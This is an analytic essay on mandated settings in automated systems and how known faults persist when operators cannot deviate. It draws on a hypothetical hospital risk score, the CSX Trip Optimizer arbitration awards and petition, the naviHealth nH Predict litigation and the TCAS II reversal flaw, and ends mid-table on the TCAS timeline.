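# Mandated settings in AI systems: how known faults stay in use when operators cannot deviate

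## What a mandated setting is and who can change it

A mandated setting is a configuration, threshold, mode or operating procedure that the person running an automated system must use and may not change. Pilots, train drivers, nurses and case managers all work with equipment whose behaviour someone else decided. This is usually convenient, because every unit runs alike and nobody has to ask which rules a colleague was following. But when a mandated setting has a fault, everyone must keep using it until someone with the power to correct it does so. Locomotive engineers were in this position when their employers required them to use a faulty program.

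In a hypothetical hospital, an AI model uses each patient's heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and temperature to score their risk of sudden deterioration from 0 to 100. An alarm sounds at 70, a threshold that the company selling the model chose and locked in the software. The hospital's written procedure tells nurses to call the emergency team at 70 or above. Below 70, they must continue checks every four hours and not call. The model gives heavy weight to heart rate, which beta-blockers, a common class of heart medicine, keep low. A patient taking them can therefore be going into shock with a score of 55.

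The nurse is the *operator*, the person who runs or supervises the system. The hospital is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the system to use and directs the operators. The *setting authority* is whoever is allowed to choose or change the setting, a power the vendor and the hospital share here. A *known fault* is one that someone has credible evidence of and can act on, by correcting the setting, stopping use of the system or just reporting the fault. *Lock-in* is the continued use of a setting with a known fault because the people who encounter the fault are not allowed to deviate from the setting and the people allowed to change it have not done so. On the ward, lock-in begins when a nurse has good grounds to think the score is wrong for patients on beta-blockers but is still not allowed to call the team at 55. The term assigns no blame, as the vendor may not have heard of the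 problem yet.

"Operator" has a different meaning in the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, it covers providers (those who develop a system and put it on the market), deployers, importers and distributors. In the Act's terms, the nurse is a "natural person" to whom the hospital assigns human oversight, not an operator.

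### What a setting authority can fix

A vendor, a hospital or a legislator can mandate at least five settings in an AI system, of which the threshold is the most obvious.

| Element | On the invented ward | Who can change it there |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The trained model that computes the score | The vendor, through a software update |
| Decision threshold | The alarm sounds at 70 | The vendor |
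| Operating mode | The score runs for every patient, with no switch to charting by hand | The hospital |
| Permitted inputs | Four vital signs, with no field for medicines | The vendor |
| Procedure on an output | Call the team at 70 or above; below 70, check every four hours | The hospital |

Every threshold misses some patients, so missing some does not in itself make a threshold faulty. Lowering the figure from 70 to 50 would catch more patients in danger but also set off more false alarms, and somebody has to choose between the two risks. The fault on the ward is that the score misses a recognisable group, for a reason the vendor did not consider when it chose the figure. The table also shows that more than one party could fix this. The vendor could add a field for medicines or lower the threshold for patients on beta-blockers. The hospital cannot make either change, but it could immediately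 rewrite its procedure to let nurses call the team on their own judgement.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has drawn up a similar inventory for real products in its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The agency asks manufacturers to describe every element that a user can configure, such as software inputs, model parameters and alert thresholds. Manufacturers should also state who makes each choice (a clinician, an administrator, the patient) and whether it applies to one patient, one clinical site or a whole hospital network. The FDA also wants the labelling to explain how end users can tell which operating point (in effect, the threshold that turns a score into an alarm) a device is using, which implies that some users cannot already see it.

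A setting that the nurse cannot change may still not stay constant. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional association, warns in *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use* that software updates, which may be frequent and delivered over the internet, can dramatically alter how an AI system performs and disrupt the operator's understanding of it. The vendor could replace the model overnight, and the nurse would see the same screen and the same 70 in the morning even though the calculation had changed.

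Legislators sometimes set the procedure themselves. Under *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, deployers of systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

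### How authority divides

Hospitals had to decide who controls ordinary alarms well before AI. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, said in its *R3 Report* (2013) that a hospital's alarm policy should cover, among other things, who may set alarm parameters, who may change them and who may switch them off. MercyOne Dubuque Medical Center's *Management of Clinical Alarm Systems* addresses this authority and also aims to customise parameters to the individual patient, to reduce alarms of no clinical significance. The invented hospital is stricter than this, and a real ward may well give its staff more freedom to change settings.

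The vendor of an AI product may not be free to change it either, because a manufacturer may have to go back to the regulator before altering an authorised device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an alternative for changes that the manufacturer can foresee. The manufacturer sets out the planned modifications in a marketing submission, along with the methods for developing and validating them and an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission for each. The vendor could therefore correct the ward's fault fairly quickly, but only if it had foreseen the problem with beta-blockers and included a lower threshold for patients taking them in its plan.

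European law gives the deployer its own reason to leave the setting alone. Under *Article 25* of the AI Act (European Commission text), a deployer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's obligations. Article 3 defines such a modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Moving the alarm from 70 to 50 would presumably not count if the vendor had assessed the whole range, but it might if the vendor had assessed only 70. Hospitals have little guidance on this. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

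Setting authorities fix settings for mostly ordinary reasons. A regulator certifies the product that the vendor tested, so a ward that runs a different configuration loses that assurance. Staff who share a system want it to behave the same way on the night shift as on the day shift. A fixed setting makes it easier to establish who answers for a harm. It also costs less, since the vendor tests and the hospital teaches only one configuration. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) adds a reason from safety engineering, where rules on how people may use a system are among the constraints that keep it out of dangerous states.

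### Taking over, declining and changing the setting

Keeping a human in control can mean three different freedoms, which people often confuse. The nurse may be free to take over in the moment, by calling the emergency team for a grey, sweating patient even though a score of 55 hasn't set off the alarm. She may be free to decline the system, by taking this patient off the score and charting by hand. Or she may be free to change the setting for future cases, so that from tomorrow the alarm sounds at 50 for anyone on beta-blockers. A hospital can grant any one of these freedoms without the others.

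Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, can disregard, override or reverse its output, and can intervene or bring it to a safe halt. These powers let overseers take over or decline to use the system, but they don't include changing the setting for the next patient. They also concern what the product makes possible, not what the employer permits, so a nurse may have a working override button that hospital policy forbids her to press.

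Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses an office coffee machine to distinguish changing the present case from changing the permanent setting. The machine has a knob for adding water or coffee beyond the preset amount. Turning the knob is an *intervention* if it affects only one cup, and a *reconfiguration* if it changes every later cup, including those of colleagues who were not asked. Herrmann emphasizes the effect on colleagues because people who share a system have to be confident of finding it in the state they expect.

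His second example, which is closer to safety, is an assistant in some lorries that brakes automatically to prevent rear-end collisions. When cars merge closely in front at a motorway entrance, the assistant can brake unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off and occasionally forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which it resumes and signals that it is on. If a driver presses the button at every entrance, rather than once in an odd situation, that is evidence that somebody should reconfigure the assistant. Likewise, a single call at 55 on the ward is little evidence about the threshold, but ten such calls, all for patients on beta-blockers, are a good argument for changing it.

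Herrmann counts a change as an intervention if the system later returns to its regular state. He sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they demand, from pausing a process to managing side effects across several. Some of the levels include changes to future cases, so a user may alter a rule for a certain type of future case and still be intervening, provided the change expires. A nurse who could lower the alarm to 50 for one patient for one night would be intervening. If she and her colleagues renewed the change every evening for a year, they would in effect have reconfigured the ward's alarm without anyone's approval. Herrmann derived the levels by analysis, without experiments, and he acknowledges that he has found no complete interface of the kind he describes. His distinction is useful for sorting cases, but he leaves it to later research to determine whether controls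 built on it would make anyone safer.

Declining is usually more disruptive than taking over, because stopping a system can interrupt the work and require an awkward restart. Herrmann observes that people therefore avoid the emergency stop and let the process run, sometimes using a *workaround*, an unofficial way past the setting. The nurse, for example, might enter a false temperature to push the score over 70, which would bring the team but leave a record of a correct alarm.

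### Known to whom

Calling a fault "known" says little without specifying who knew about it. On the hypothetical ward, the night nurses might suspect that the score is wrong by the third week, the hospital's safety committee might see a pattern in the second month, the vendor might confirm the fault in the fourth, and the regulator might read about it much later.

A vendor may also know of a limitation before users do, such as that its training data contained few patients of some kind. The FDA's draft guidance uses such a case as its example of a limitation that belongs in the labelling even when it is too mild to warrant a formal warning. HFES points out that developers may be unaware of biases that entered a model during training, and that users, who are generally different people, are even less likely to understand the limits of that training. Often, each party probably has only part of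 the information needed to diagnose a fault. The nurse knows that two patients collapsed at 55, and the vendor knows that hardly anyone in its data took beta-blockers.

Dobbe, drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, lists what a controller needs to keep a process safe: a goal, the ability to affect the system's state, the ability to observe that state, and a model of how the process works. A mandated setting tends to divide these between people. The nurse observes the patients but relies on the vendor, who does not see them, to change the threshold. Unless the nurse's reports reach the vendor, nobody is in a position to correct the setting.

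European law covers part of that process. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, a deployer that has "reason to consider" that using a high-risk system according to its instructions may present a risk must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and must suspend use. These duties begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the category of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. They fall on the hospital, and the article does not specify when a night nurse's suspicion gives the hospital "reason to consider" that there is a risk.

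### Lock-in, unnoticed faults and over-trust

A patient on beta-blockers deteriorates with a heart rate of 55, and nobody calls the team. An investigator could not tell from the log alone which of several things went wrong.

Perhaps nobody had noticed the fault, and the nurse, the hospital and the vendor had no reason to doubt the score. In that case the failure would be one of detection, and loosening the rules would not have helped this patient, because the nurse would have done the same thing.

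Or perhaps the hospital had always allowed nurses to call the team on their own judgement, and this nurse saw the 55 and stopped checking the patient. That would be over-trust, which Herrmann, following Okamura and Yamada, defines as badly calibrated trust that exceeds the system's actual reliability. Dobbe recounts how, in May 2016, a Tesla running on "Autopilot" hit a lorry crossing the road near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system could not identify the crossing lorry, and that the design permitted the driver's overreliance and let him disengage from driving for long periods, contrary to the manufacturer's guidance. The driver was therefore not solely to blame, although no rule prevented him from braking.

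In lock-in, the nurse doubts the score and has grounds to, but she does not call the team because the procedure forbids it. Permission would have changed what she did, whereas it would have made no difference in the other two cases. This is a fairly good test, though real cases will blur it, because a nurse who has been unable to act on her doubts for years may well stop having them. To apply the test, an investigator has to find out what she believed that night and what the hospital allowed her to do, neither of which is in the alarm log.

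## How operators are bound to a setting

A hospital that wants to stop its nurses from calling the emergency team at a score of 55 can write a rule against it, as the hypothetical hospital did. It could also install a call button that doesn't work below 70, let only the duty doctor call the team, or leave nurses free to call but count every call below 70 against them at their yearly appraisal. A nurse might say "I couldn't call" in all four cases, but each arrangement restricts her in a different way, and the remedy for one will often do nothing about another. For example, a new rule permitting early calls doesn't help if the button still won't work below 70.

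| Kind of binding | Taking over in the moment | Declining the system | Changing the setting for later cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls that do not respond | Lost | Lost, if the off switch is dead too | Not affected |
| Permissions held by someone else | Lost only if the permission covers it | Lost only if the permission covers it | Usually lost |
| Rules that require use | Kept, unless the rule also dictates the response | Lost | Not affected, though few operators have it |
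| Targets or penalties | Kept on paper, at a price | Kept on paper, at a price | Not affected |

The ward's rule specifies what the nurse must do at each score, so she can't decline to use the system or take over from it. A rule that only required people to switch a system on would leave them free to take over once it was running. An operator can also be under several constraints at once, in which case removing one may change nothing.

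Trip Optimizer, a cruise control for freight locomotives, has bound its users in more than one of these ways. GE first sold it, and Wabtec sells it now. It uses the train's length and weight, the gradients, the weather and the state of the track to work out how to cover a route on the least fuel. It then operates the throttle and the dynamic brake, which slows a train by using the locomotive's motors as generators. The ordinary version leaves the air brakes, the main means of stopping a freight train, to the engineer (train driver).

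The best evidence on how the program binds engineers is two awards by Public Law Board No. 7384, *Award No. 59* and the earlier Award No. 56, which settle disputes over two speeding trains. The engineers' union, the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen (BLET), attached both awards to comments it filed in March 2025 with the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the American regulator of railway safety. The union also attached engineers' reports of faults they had encountered.

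One of those reports, reprinted in the union's filing, describes a malfunction that kept Will Orbach-Schultz, who works for the Canadian railway CN, from taking manual control of his locomotive. He was slowing for a siding under dynamic braking when Trip Optimizer prompted him to take over. He tried, but the locomotive stayed in automatic mode. He stopped the train with the air brakes, and then found that the locomotive did not respond to the throttle, the dynamic brake or the direction control until he reset the onboard computer. This is one man's account, and the system was not designed to behave this way. But although he was allowed to take over, for a while he could do so only through the air brakes, which the program did not control.

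Permissions differ in that they can bind the deployer as well as the operator when someone else holds them. An engineer who finds a fault in Trip Optimizer cannot rewrite the program, and the railway probably cannot either. Award 56 called the defect in that case "solely GE's responsibility". CSX Transportation, the railway in both awards, has also had to ask the FRA to approve a version of the program that operates the air brakes.

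### Two speeding trains

On 14 January 2014, CSX employee W. F. Suber was driving a train from Jacksonville, Florida, to Manchester, Georgia, in a locomotive equipped with Trip Optimizer. R. Brumfield, a CSX supervisor, later testified that employees had to use Trip Optimizer wherever the company had installed it, and that the engineer controlled neither the speed nor the braking while it was running.

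When Suber set up the program, it included a 25 mph restriction well into the journey. For about 230 miles the program complied with every restriction on the route. By his account, he contacted the person in charge of the track two miles before the 25 mph zone, got permission to proceed and saw the restriction on his screen. The program prompted him to select a track so that it could recalculate. He entered Track 1 and turned his attention to sounding the horn for people working near the line. Then he saw the trackside slow board, looked at the speedometer and realised that the train was not slowing. The 25 mph restriction had disappeared from the screen. He took manual control and slowed the train, but it entered the zone at 42 mph.

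CSX suspended him for 65 days for speeding and for failing to sound his horn in the proper sequence at a crossing. It also revoked his federal engineer's certificate for six months.

Five months after Suber's run, on 10 June 2014, M. C. Hester was driving a train from Savannah, Georgia, to Cayce. Like Suber, he was using Trip Optimizer as required. The program did not slow the train for a temporary 10 mph zone at the Savannah River bridge. A second CSX supervisor, F. P. Cokley, testified that it should at least have warned Hester that it could not slow the train and that he should take over, but that it did not. Hester took over anyway, but too late, and the train ran at up to 23 mph. CSX suspended him for 60 days but decided that the incident did not justify revoking his certificate.

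Both men challenged their suspensions before Public Law Board No. 7384, an arbitration panel with one neutral member, one from the company and one from the union. The board held that an engineer remains responsible for the train's speed even when the program is running, and that Suber had technically broken two operating rules. It wrote in his case that it would have denied his claim if speeding had been the only issue.

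The testimony of CSX's own supervisor, Brumfield, changed the outcome. He said that GE had found a software defect that corroborated Suber's account of the vanishing restriction, and that other employees had reported the same kind of malfunction, in which the speed had "dropped out ahead of them". GE had advertised that Trip Optimizer "eliminates over-speeding". The board concluded that it was arbitrary, meaning without a rational basis, to suspend an employee for relying on a defective system that the company had required him to use. It applied the same reasoning to Hester and ordered CSX to make good both men's losses from the suspensions.

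Suber also had an assurance to point to, since Brumfield admitted telling employees that they would not be accountable for speeding as long as Trip Optimizer was running. The board held that CSX could not give that assurance and then punish someone who had relied on it, so it barred discipline of any length in Suber's case. The ruling is hard to fault on fairness, but the assurance was poor safety policy because an engineer who believes it has less reason to watch the speedometer.

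### Free to take over, not to decline

Both engineers were free to take over from the program, and both did. The controls responded, and CSX never claimed that they should have left the program alone. But they were not free to decline to use it, either by driving the whole trip by hand or by switching it off before a restriction that worried them. The awards do not settle how far ahead of a restriction an engineer could take over and still count as using the system, so the boundary between taking over and declining is a little uncertain.

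The difference matters because taking over works only if the operator notices the fault in time. At 42 mph a train covers two miles in just under three minutes. In roughly that time Suber spoke to the person in charge of the track, answered a prompt from the program and sounded the horn. The program gave him no alarm, and a missing number on a screen is easy to overlook. Someone driving by hand would have had the same distractions but would at least have known that slowing the train was his job.

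Taking over protects much better against a fault that recurs in the same place. One engineer in the BLET filing reports that whenever a signal requires a lower speed through a crossover (a link between parallel tracks), Trip Optimizer will run the train at 45 mph unless he intervenes. SMART-TD, the conductors' union, makes a similar complaint in *CSX threatens engineers jobs with new zero zero autopilot technology*, and adds that a crew that failed to correct a 15 mph excess could lose its certification. An engineer who knows about the crossover can prepare for it, but Suber could not prepare for a restriction that the program had displayed correctly two miles earlier.

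It is less clear that a right to decline would have prevented either incident. Suber had watched the program work properly for 230 miles, and the award records no doubt on his part before it failed. He would quite possibly have used it voluntarily. By the test applied to the nurse, his case looks more like an unnoticed fault or over-trust in the system than like lock-in. The colleagues who had already seen a speed restriction disappear were the most likely to have used a right to decline, but CSX's requirement, as Brumfield described it, made no exception for them.

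CSX certainly knew of a fault in Trip Optimizer before the June incident. Brumfield testified at a CSX hearing on 20 February 2014, less than four months before Hester's train sped across the bridge, and CSX still required engineers to use the system. But the awards do not prove that the same defect caused both events, so the fault on Hester's train may not have been the one CSX knew about. In January the restriction disappeared from the screen, whereas the June award describes a failure to slow and a failure to warn. GE said that it had identified the June fault and repaired it in newer software, but it did not name the January fault, and the award does not give the software's release date.

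The board also left CSX's requirement to use the program in place. Its job was to interpret the agreement between CSX and the union, so it dealt with the suspensions and did not consider whether the requirement should continue. By the union's count, GE had installed five versions of the program on CSX's locomotives, and Suber's engine had the second. The board only hoped that GE had removed the defects from the later versions. Suber's certificate was a separate matter, still under appeal when the board took up his case in December 2015, almost two years after the incident. The federal workplace safety agency had already rejected his separate complaint that CSX had retaliated against him for reporting the malfunction.

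The awards deserve more weight than most of the rest of the BLET filing. A neutral arbitrator wrote them after both sides had presented evidence, and the most damaging testimony came from the company's own supervisors. However, BLET chose which awards to attach to a document opposing CSX's plans, and two awards cannot show how often Trip Optimizer fails or how other boards have ruled. The awards also establish CSX's requirement only as of 2014. BLET says some railways have since made such systems the primary way of driving a train, with the engineer as the backup, but it does not name the railways or quote their rules.

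### CSX's request to automate the air brakes

The plans that BLET opposed concern a function called "zero-to-zero", which would let Trip Optimizer start a train from rest and bring it to a stop. This requires the program to control the air brakes. CSX submitted its safety plan to the Federal Railroad Administration on 11 November 2024, according to the agency's notice, *CSX Transportation, Inc. Petition for Approval of Product Safety Plan* (2025). CSX says in the plan that driving more miles automatically will reduce fuel use and emissions. A qualified crew will still supervise the train, take manual control when necessary and keep overall responsibility for safety.

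CSX had been preparing the case for several years. It began tests in December 2020 and continued them on several main lines through 2021, Trains magazine reported in 2022. Corey Davis, the CSX fuel director who led the programme, said the trains made "hundreds and hundreds" of starts and the system handled 200-car coal trains on some of the railway's hilliest track. Staff from CSX, Wabtec and the FRA rode in a passenger car to monitor the runs. CSX expected to save about 5 million gallons of diesel a year, roughly 1.3% of its consumption, worth nearly $18.5 million at that year's prices.

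Davis also made a safety argument. A long freight train can pull apart if its cars bunch up and then stretch suddenly, which is most likely when it starts, stops, or applies or releases its air brakes. He said that no train had separated while Trip Optimizer was driving in the tests. Gary Wolf, a derailment investigator, supports him in *Conductors' union opposes CSX proposal to use Trip Optimizer's automatic start* (Stephens, 2025). Wolf argues that engineers vary in skill, and that software that can calculate the forces within a train could bring an average or weak engineer up to the standard of the best.

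This is a serious argument for automation, and the two awards don't refute it. Better handling of the forces in a train on every trip could prevent more accidents than an occasional software fault causes. But the tests are too small to settle the question. If CSX made 600 starts without a separation, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 200, at 95% confidence. Davis gave no rate for engineers driving similar trains by hand, so the two can't be compared. Successful starts are also weak evidence about rare faults like the one Suber met, which appeared only after 230 miles of correct operation.

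The unions' evidence has the opposite weakness. SMART-TD commissioned an online survey of its engineers and conductors, which its legislative director describes in *CSX Petition for Approval of Product Safety Plan* (Hynes, 2025). Of 2,727 respondents, 64% said that they had experienced overspeed with Trip Optimizer engaged, and 91% that it had handed control back while the train was moving. Respondents worked for several railways, not only CSX. They reported only whether these things had ever happened, so someone with one incident in ten years counts the same as someone with an incident every week. A handover in motion may also be normal, since the ordinary version is supposed to return control in situations it cannot handle. Members answered voluntarily while their union was campaigning against the petition, and the stated 1.9-point margin of error does not correct for that. The survey is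 reasonable evidence that overspeeds happen to many crews, but it gives no estimate of how often they happen per trip.

Existing versions of Trip Optimizer can give the engineer advice on when to apply the air brakes and how much. In the survey, 62% of members who had received such advice said that at least once they had followed it and found the braking inadequate. Hynes says that engineers coped by adding more braking themselves. Under zero-to-zero, the same calculation would operate the brakes directly. The engineer could then no longer decline it by ignoring it, and would have to realise that something was wrong and interrupt the automatic action.

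Hynes goes further and says the crew would have to choose between the program's braking and the emergency brake, which can itself derail a train. That appears to overstate the case, because CSX's plan provides for manual operation. Even another opponent, the union federation TTD, accepts this in *FRA Must Deny CSX’s Request for Approval of Risky Automated Train Technology* (2025). TTD objects instead to the delay while the engineer switches the system off and regains control of the brakes. It also points out that the system has no sensors for obstacles, so the engineer would have to spot a hazard and then quickly take over. CSX and Wabtec could measure how long this takes, and the measurement would be more useful than either side's description of the controls.

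The FRA had not decided by 6 March 2025, when Stephens reported that CSX's earlier request, made in 2022, was also unresolved. He attributed the delay partly to the need for a detailed study and partly to the agency's reluctance to approve such requests under the Biden administration. A CSX spokesman said the review was pending. Any later ruling should appear in the agency's docket, FRA-2024-0126. CSX has meanwhile kept buying the underlying product, Trip Optimizer. In February, CSX (2026) announced a $670 million order that includes it, for 100 new locomotives and 50 modernised ones, but did not say whether they would have automatic air braking.

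### naviHealth and the one per cent target

Older Americans who leave hospital often need a few weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing home before going home. For members of Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public health insurance for over-65s, a private insurer decides how much of this care to cover. One such insurer, UnitedHealth, paid more than $1 billion in 2020 for naviHealth, whose algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how many days of care a patient will need. The operators here are the clinical employees who manage patients' cases, and they can presumably see when a patient is recovering more slowly than the algorithm predicted.

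The claim about targets comes from STAT, a health news outlet. It reported that, according to internal documents, managers set these employees a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarises that report. STAT also reported that the margin had previously been 3%.

Such margins are extremely narrow. If the algorithm projects 17 days, 3% is about twelve hours and 1% about four. Stays are normally counted in whole days, so a 1% margin applied to each patient would allow no deviation from any projection under 100 days. Managers may have applied it to an average over many patients, in which case an employee with 20 patients, each projected to stay 17 days, would have had 3.4 days to spare in total. The employee could then use their judgement about any one patient but not about very many, because a single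 patient who needed an extra week would use up the margin twice over unless others left early.

The families of two dead Medicare Advantage members, including Gene Lokken, for whom the case is named, began the lawsuit in 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care in breach of their insurance agreements. They also allege that the tool overrode physicians' decisions and that the company disciplined employees who departed from the tool's projections. If that last allegation is true, employees could be punished for missing the target. The plaintiffs have yet to prove these claims in court.

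UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm decides coverage. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, called the tool a guide for informing providers and families about the help a patient may need, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The spokesperson said that coverage decisions follow the government's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that the suit has no merit. The denial could be true even if STAT's report is accurate, because managers can judge employees by how closely patients' stays match the algorithm's output even if the algorithm makes no coverage decisions. The denial therefore addresses the plaintiffs' main allegation more directly than it addresses the report about targets.

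So far the court has ruled only on procedure. A judge let the suit continue and later refused UnitedHealth's request to split the exchange of evidence into stages. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce documents, granting the plaintiffs' requests wholly or partly in six of seven categories, as Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports. Those documents could show whether the target existed, how managers calculated it and what happened to employees who missed it, but the court has not yet decided any of those points.

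The plaintiffs also want to represent other members, which requires the court to certify a class. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until 14 September 2026 to disclose expert declarations supporting certification. In August the two sides were arguing about a new defence that UnitedHealth wanted to invoke, the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing over prices that a regulator has accepted. UnitedHealth wanted to use it because the plaintiffs seek, among other things, part of the premiums they paid. The plaintiffs replied in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed on 17 August, that the company could have raised this defence months earlier. A trial still looks some way off, because the court's *Scheduling Order* (2025) allowed work on trial experts to continue until April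 2027, and the court has since moved some of the deadlines back.

### A rule of use and a numerical target

The evidence is stronger for CSX than for naviHealth. CSX's supervisor testified that a rule required Trip Optimizer, and arbitrators relied on his testimony. The evidence for the naviHealth target comes from press reports of internal documents, and the litigation has not reached the merits. If the reports are right, the two companies bound their operators in nearly opposite ways.

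CSX's rule removed the engineer's choice at the start of a trip but still allowed intervention during it. The reported target would have limited how often the employee could disagree with the algorithm's projections, though she could still have rejected any single one. It would also have been hardest on employees whose patients the algorithm served worst. Someone with unusually frail patients would need many exceptions, and each justified exception would count against her as much as a careless one.

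The methods also differ in who answers for a bad result. Suber could point to a requirement that his employer admitted, and the board held that the employer could not reasonably punish him for complying. An employee under a target has no such defence, because if she follows the projection and the patient suffers, the company can say the tool was only a guide and the judgement was hers. Yet her figures get worse if she departs from it. The deployer gets much of the uniformity of a rule without having to take responsibility for one, and an outsider who reads only the written policy will conclude that staff have full discretion.

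For the same reason, the two bindings need different remedies. CSX could have released its engineers with one sentence allowing them to drive by hand after a reported fault. A similar sentence at naviHealth would have repeated what the company already says. Laws that protect clinicians who override an algorithm may deal with open discipline, but managers can still put pressure on staff through appraisals and workloads. naviHealth would have to drop the target, or exclude from the calculation any patients for whom an employee has recorded a clinical reason. Otherwise staff have a motive not to record their disagreements, and the company loses evidence about where the algorithm goes wrong.

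A rule to use a system can easily become a target once the system measures its own use. One report in the union's filing describes a train that broke apart violently while Trip Optimizer was handling it, with flammable hazardous materials in the five cars behind the break. It ends with the engineer's automatic usage for the day, which was 96%. The report does not say that the railway set a minimum or penalised low scores. But a railway that can compute that percentage for each engineer could drop the written requirement, rank its engineers by the figure, and still find that few drove by hand.

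## How a known fault stays in use

A known fault stays in use because correcting it takes time, not only because operators are forbidden to deviate. They have to work with the fault in the meantime. CSX's engineers were still using Trip Optimizer almost four months after a CSX supervisor testified to its defect.

Correcting a faulty setting takes time because it involves six steps. Someone has to notice that something went wrong and report it to a person who can act. Someone with technical knowledge has to establish that the setting caused the problem, rather than the operator, a broken sensor or bad luck. The setting authority has to decide on a change. Engineers then have to build and test a fix, and every deployer has to install it. The steps can overlap, and if the fix doesn't work, everyone has to go back to identifying the cause.

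A simple estimate converts the delay into harm:

expected harm = exposures per day × chance of harm per exposure × days until the last unit has a working fix

An exposure is an occasion when the fault could hurt someone. Suppose the vendor of the hypothetical deterioration score has sold it to 200 hospitals. Across all of them, 50 patients a day on beta-blockers deteriorate while their scores stay below 70, and one in 1,000 of these patients dies because help came late. The fault then causes one death every 20 days. These figures are invented, as are the delays in the table.

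| Step | On the hypothetical wards | Days | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| First observation | A nurse notices that a patient who collapsed had scored 55 | 40 | 2 |
| Report | Her account reaches the vendor | 10 | 0.5 |
| Attribution | The vendor traces the low score to beta-blockers | 150 | 7.5 |
| Decision | The vendor decides to lower the threshold for these patients | 60 | 3 |
| Tested fix | The vendor validates the new threshold | 100 | 5 |
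| Installation | All 200 hospitals install it | 360 | 18 |
| Total | | 720 | 36 |

This estimate assumes the same expected number of deaths each day, so shortening the longest steps would save the most lives. Attribution and installation take up 510 of the 720 days. Halving the installation time would save nine lives on average, compared with a quarter of a life for halving the reporting time.

The estimate overstates the deaths during installation because it counts every hospital as unprotected until the last one has the fix. Nine people would die during that step, instead of 18, if the hospitals installed the fix at a steady pace, but the number would stay close to 18 if most of them waited for the deadline.

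It also leaves out what people can do before a fix exists. By day 200 the vendor knows the cause and could warn the hospitals without waiting for its fix to be ready. The hospitals could then let nurses call the emergency team on their own judgement. If this prevented half of the remaining 26 deaths, it would save 13 lives, which is more than would be saved by halving the installation time. Each day before attribution would then lead to twice as many deaths as each day after it.

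### The reversal flaw in TCAS II

Airline pilots must obey the commands of TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, even when an air traffic controller tells them to do something else. Version 7.0, which became mandatory in Europe in 2000, had a flaw that engineers described in print that same year. European airlines had until December 2015 to replace that version.

TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each will reach its closest point to the TCAS aircraft. When that time falls below a threshold, typically 25 to 30 seconds, it commands the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange data so that one commands a climb and the other a descent.

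This works if both crews obey. If one does not, the best course may be to reverse the other crew's command, for example from "descend" to "climb". Early versions of TCAS could not do this between two equipped aircraft, because the designers had assumed that pilots would follow the system's commands. Chludzinski (2009) explains in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 Using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator* that this assumption was false, so version 7.0 introduced reversals. But that version would not reverse a command while two aircraft converging in altitude remained within 100 feet of each other vertically, according to *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a pilot briefing from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation.

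Suppose aircraft A and B are flying level at the same height on converging courses. A controller notices late and tells A to descend. A moment later, TCAS commands A to climb and B to descend. A's crew follows the controller, B's crew follows TCAS, and both aircraft descend at 1,500 feet per minute. After 20 seconds, each has lost 500 feet and they are still at the same height. B should now climb, but the 100-foot condition blocks the reversal as long as the two descend together.

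The condition was probably a reasonable precaution. When two aircraft are almost level, a small error in measured altitude can make the lower one appear to be the higher one, and a reversal could then steer them into each other. Chabert and Drévillon (2008) say in *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1* that the designers took care to establish the aircraft's relative positions before allowing a reversal.

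A second rule made the problem worse. Each unit kept its original command if it calculated that the command would work, assuming its own pilot obeyed. A's unit therefore went on predicting a climb that wasn't happening. If A had priority, which depended on the aircraft's transponder addresses, this could also prevent B's unit from reversing its command.

Version 7.1 corrects both problems. It compares the aircraft's actual vertical speed with the commanded one and, if the pilot is not complying, uses the actual speed in its calculation. It also relaxes the 100-foot condition. In the example, B's crew would hear "Climb, climb NOW".

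### Fifteen years to replace version 7.0

Researchers first found the flaw by analysis. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which tested TCAS for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), raised concerns about reversals in December 1999, too late to change version 7.0. In April 2000 a EUROCONTROL project published a working paper describing the problem. The project's staff later found real cases in European traffic from 2001.

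| Period | What happened | Months |
|---|---|---|
| April 2000 to July 2004 | From the working paper to a full change proposal | 51 |
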